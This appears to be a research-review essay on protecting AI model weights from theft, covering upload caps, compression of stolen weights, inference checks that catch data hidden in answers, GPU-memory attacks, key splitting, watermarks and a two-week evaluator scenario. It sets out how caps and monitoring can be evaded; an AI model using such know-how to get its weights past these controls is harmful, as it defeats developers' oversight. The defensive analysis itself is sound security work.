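In February 2024, Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* made an early, detailed case for capping how much data can leave a data centre. It argued that if a developer heavily compressed its leading model's answers, the model might send out less data over its whole life than its weights contain. An intruder would then reach the total cap before copying all the weights. The author gave a 25% chance that this could cheaply stop anyone who didn't get past the data centre's physical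 security, and about a 60% chance that caps would at least be a useful line of defence.

A total limit on outgoing data is more practical for a service with fewer users. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) assumes that an average user receives ten pages of text a day, or about 30 kilobytes. A service with 100 million such users sends out three terabytes a day, so it exceeds the 3.6 terabytes of weights in the paper's example within two days. A bank with 10,000 users needs only 300 megabytes a day, and at that rate sending a terabyte would take about nine years. Video is much harder to accommodate, because half an hour of it uses as much data as a day's text for more than 37,000 people.

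A developer can tighten the cap by compressing the answers. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) reduced a model's answers to about 3% of their original size by having the model rewrite them briefly and then encoding the result. In a more extreme design, a weak model outside the cap sends ten yes-or-no questions to a strong model inside it, so only the ten one-bit answers have to leave. On easier tests, the weak model then solved 23–72% of the problems that it had failed and the strong model could solve. But it did nearly as well on most tests when it answered its own questions, so much of the gain came from a second attempt rather than from the strong model. The brief rewrite looks more useful for now.

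Caps also hinder ordinary work. Under the SL5 Standard, staff have to use encrypted drives to carry any transfer that exceeds the cap, and Thiergart and colleagues warn that this may make it infeasible to train one model across several sites. They also say that a developer needs other controls if the weights are not much larger than the data that has to leave.

At least one developer, Anthropic, has begun capping outbound data. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the caps as "preliminary". The company expects them to become strict enough over time to make it very difficult to steal model weights before being detected. It had already benefited from having to find out what data left its systems and why.

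### Compression and detection

An intruder can compress the weights too. In January 2026, Brown and colleagues reported that a thief willing to spend computing power on restoring a model afterwards could shrink it by a factor of 16 to 100, which they estimated could shorten a theft from months to days. They showed the 16-fold reduction on a model with only 1.5 billion parameters and did not fully test the largest reductions, so the 100-fold figure is uncertain for a frontier model. Even a 16-fold reduction would cut the 11.6 days to about 17 hours.

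A shorter theft gives the developer less time to notice. If the chance of noticing is p on each day, the chance that a theft lasting T days goes unnoticed is

(1 − p)ᵀ.

The table applies this to a one-terabyte model behind a cap of one megabyte per second. Brown and colleagues assume the 0.1% daily chance for an attacker who takes care to stay hidden.

| Theft | Time needed | Chance it goes unnoticed, if p is 10% | Chance it goes unnoticed, if p is 0.1% |
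|---|---|---|---|
| Full size | 11.6 days | 30% | 99% |
| Compressed to a sixteenth | 17 hours | 93% | 99.9% |
| Full size, with checks on the answers | 6.3 years | Almost none | 10% |
| Compressed, with checks on the answers | 145 days | Almost none | 87% |

The checks in the last two rows are meant to catch an intruder who hides pieces of the weights in the model's ordinary answers, which a cap has to let through. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which a separate server recalculates how likely the model was to choose each word, using the same random seed. Answers with hidden data depart from the expected words. On a model with 30 billion parameters, the check left an intruder less than 0.5% of the traffic to use, which makes a theft at least 200 times slower. The checking server also needs the weights,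 so the developer has another machine to protect.

These figures suggest that a cap gives little protection unless somebody watches the traffic closely. An uncompressed theft would take 6.3 years, longer than any plausible secrecy lifetime, but a theft that takes 145 days falls within the earlier estimate of two months to a year for that lifetime.

Brown and colleagues also tried to make the weights themselves harder to steal. Training a model to resist compression raised the thief's cost by only 3–10%. They then tried regularly changing the model's weights without changing its answers, so that pieces stolen at different times would not fit together. They found that an attacker could undo the changes.

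### Why a cap does not stop a hostile host

*Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration* points out that weights can leave a data centre over its internet connection or be carried out the front door. A cap on outgoing data limits only the first route. Brown and colleagues assume the thief is not a physical insider, who could copy the weights to a USB drive, and Redwood Research makes a similar exception.

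The bank's administrator is such an insider, and could use a forged attestation to decrypt the weights on the bank's own disks. The cap on network traffic would not prevent this, because nothing large crosses the network and the bank would control the cap anyway.

A host can also try to read the weights from the GPU's memory. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) reports that NVIDIA's confidential computing restricts access to this memory but leaves the weights there in plaintext. Someone who probes the hardware or bypasses the restriction through the firmware could read them. Developers that rent servers also face this risk because they don't physically control the machines.

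CloakLM scatters the weights around the GPU's memory, so a raw copy is hard to reassemble. It runs on existing hardware and slows the model very little. Its stated goal is "cost imposition, not secrecy". It may hinder someone who taps the connection to the GPU, but it does not cover an attacker who has taken over the host's operating system or hypervisor, and the bank's administrator controls the hypervisor from the start.

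### Splitting keys or weights between vendors

The messaging service Signal uses enclaves from several vendors to protect the keys to its users' backups. *Secret Key Recovery in a Global-Scale End-to-End Encryption System*, by Connell, Fang and colleagues, describes the system, in which an attacker has to break Intel SGX in Microsoft's cloud, AMD SEV-SNP in Google's cloud and Amazon's Nitro, all before the system next changes its keys.

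A simple way to split a key k into three parts is to choose a and b at random and calculate

c = k ⊕ a ⊕ b.

Anyone with all three parts can combine them to get k, but someone with only two learns nothing about it. A model developer could store each part of its data key in a different key service, so that an intruder who took over its Amazon account would get only one part. However, the model could not start if any of the three services were down, unless the developer used a more complicated scheme that needs only two of them.

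Splitting the key protects it only in storage. The enclave that runs the model has to put the parts together, so an attacker who breaks that enclave gets the whole key. An attacker with a forged Intel attestation would also get the parts from all three services if each relied on Intel's signature. The developer could have each service check something different, such as the processor's attestation, its location certificate and a person's approval.

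Another reason not to depend on one vendor is that whoever can certify its hardware keys can produce valid attestations without having the chip, as Gloria Z notes. A government might force a vendor in its own country to do this. Requiring approval from vendors in different countries would make such an order less useful.

The developer could also split the weights, with half the layers on an Intel server and half on an AMD server. If each server has a 10% chance of leaking and the leaks are independent, a thief has a 1% chance of getting the whole model, but a 19% chance of getting at least half of it. Half a model doesn't work by itself, though the thief may be able to train a replacement for the missing layers.

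The bank's two servers are probably not independent, because one administrator could attach interposers to both. The two halves would probably also run on GPUs from the same maker. Putting them in separate buildings under separate staff would help, but each token would then require a round trip between the buildings. If that took 20 milliseconds, the model could produce at most 50 tokens a second in any one answer.

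### Fewer recipients and less time

A developer with several customers can encrypt each customer's copy under a separate data key. A key stolen from a bank then won't open the file at an insurance company, and the developer can destroy the bank's key without cutting off the insurer. Pattern Labs and Anthropic similarly advise against using one key for too many copies. This adds little work beyond encrypting two terabytes again for each customer. But every file contains the same model, so a thief needs only one customer's file and key to get it.

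With admission by invitation, the key service sends keys only to registered processors at organisations the developer has vetted. Like a location certificate, this keeps out unknown servers but does not stop an invited customer from attacking its own servers. Vetting takes time and excludes customers who refuse it. Anthropic requires partners that host its models to have security equivalent to its own, including protection against insiders and regular tests by hired attackers.

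Short access periods reduce the time in which a break can happen. With the earlier illustrative rate of λ = 0.1 breaks a year, the chance of a leak is 18% over two years and about 0.4% over two weeks. This estimate is realistic for breaks that happen at random times, such as when an outsider discovers a new flaw, but it is far too optimistic for an insider who knows when the weights will arrive and has an interposer ready, since the TEE.fail attack takes about 15 minutes.

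The developer can limit its own staff's access in a similar way. At Anthropic, an employee who needs access to weights has to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the access expires automatically. One stolen account is then less likely to expose the weights. These steps add some delay, and two people who work together can still bypass them.

For the riskiest models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline except when an enclave needs to load the weights. An attacker with a forged attestation can then request the key only while the service is online. If a server crashes at night, customers may have to wait until somebody reconnects the key service. The developer also has to withdraw the permissions of retired enclaves, because an attacker could start an old, vulnerable version and request the key.

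A supplier can withhold the encrypted file until the customer needs it, so that a thief who gets the key early has no file to decrypt. Delivery takes a few hours over a fast connection, a tolerable delay for a planned project. The protection ends on delivery, because the customer can keep the file.

A developer that relies on a cap also has to keep the encrypted file behind it. Otherwise an intruder can send out only the tiny data key and download the file from outside the cap.

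### Sending a smaller or older model

A developer can also send out a less valuable model whose loss it could tolerate. This is the only measure here that still helps after every technical protection has failed, because it limits what a thief gains. If open-weight models have already caught up with the stolen model, the thief gains almost nothing.

A smaller model gives the customer worse answers and is easier to steal over a network. One with 30 billion parameters takes up about 60 gigabytes, which an attacker could copy out in 17 hours at one megabyte per second, even without compression. A new small model may also be better at some dangerous task than an old large one, so the developer should test what the model can do before deciding that its loss would be acceptable.

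### Marks that identify the leaked copy

If a developer gives each recipient a slightly different copy of the weights, it may be able to tell which copy leaked, much as the disc industry traces a pirated film to a player. Brown and colleagues tested a mark that slightly changes some of the weights to record the time and the data centre or server. They considered it the most promising of the defences they tested. Adding the mark to one layer took a tenth of a second on a single GPU.

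The mark was still fully readable after further training on 1.2 million tokens. That is a mild test, since Brown and colleagues used between 50 million and a billion tokens to restore their compressed models. The test also did not cover deliberate attempts to remove the mark. Two recipients could compare their copies to find the differences.

The developer has to obtain the stolen weights to read the mark. This would work for a public leak like LLaMA's, but not for a government that keeps the model on its own servers. A match also shows only where the copy came from, not whether the bank's employees stole it or somebody stole it from the bank.

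Identifying marks in a copy of the weights can discourage a recipient who fears a lawsuit or the loss of future access. If the copy leaks, the developer can also use the marks to find out which site to stop supplying, but they do not make the leaked copy work any less well.

### Two weeks with a frontier model

Suppose an outside evaluator needs two weeks to test whether an unreleased frontier model can help with serious cyberattacks. Its staff want to retrain the model and examine its internal calculations, so sending it questions is not enough. The weights take up two terabytes. The developer can send them to an enclave in the evaluator's data centre or invite the evaluator's staff to work in its own data centre.

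| Measure | Evaluator's data centre | Developer's data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on outgoing data | The evaluator's staff can get around it | The developer controls it and can search people who leave |
| Splitting the data key | Protects the stored key, but not the enclave that combines the parts | Adds little, because no copy leaves |
| A separate key for the evaluator | The developer can destroy it without affecting other copies | Useful if the evaluator gets its own copy |
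| Admission by invitation | Keeps out unknown machines, but not the evaluator's own staff | The developer can vet and escort each visitor |
| Two-week limit | Ends new key releases, but cannot remove a hidden copy | Ends the visitors' access to the building and the model |
| Withholding the encrypted file | Helps only until delivery | The file never leaves |
| A mark in the weights | May show that the evaluator's copy leaked | Helps only if the evaluator works on a separate copy |
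| An older model | Reduces the loss, but does not answer the question about the new model | Unnecessary |

The cap is far more useful at the developer's site. The developer could let the evaluator take out 10 gigabytes of results in total, which is more than a billion words but only half a per cent of the size of the full weights. The weights would still take up 125 gigabytes if compressed to a sixteenth of their size, and 20 gigabytes if compressed to a hundredth. An intruder could not get the whole model out through that connection in two weeks, even if nobody noticed the attempt.

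The chance of a leak at the evaluator's site depends mainly on the people there. Suppose there is a 2% chance that somebody with access to the servers is prepared to attack them, and that such an attack would succeed half the time. The chance of a leak is then 1%, and cutting the visit from two weeks to one would hardly change it. The developer's own copy can leak too, but that risk exists wherever the evaluation takes place.

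The evaluator has good reasons to prefer testing the model in its own building, because a developer that sees the test questions could train its next model to pass them, and some questions about weapons may be secret. An enclave in the developer's data centre could hide the questions from the developer, and its attestation could show which model is being tested. The developer would have physical access to the enclave and could attack it. But the evaluator can write new questions after a leak, at some expense, so a commercial enclave is better suited to protecting the questions than the weights. Questions that are dangerous in themselves would need stronger protection.

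I would expect most evaluations to be possible at the developer's site.

If a law or a foreign government requires the work to happen elsewhere, the developer could bring its own servers, keep them in a locked room under its own guards, and take them away after two weeks. The evaluator would provide the building and the electricity, but its staff would never be alone with the machines.
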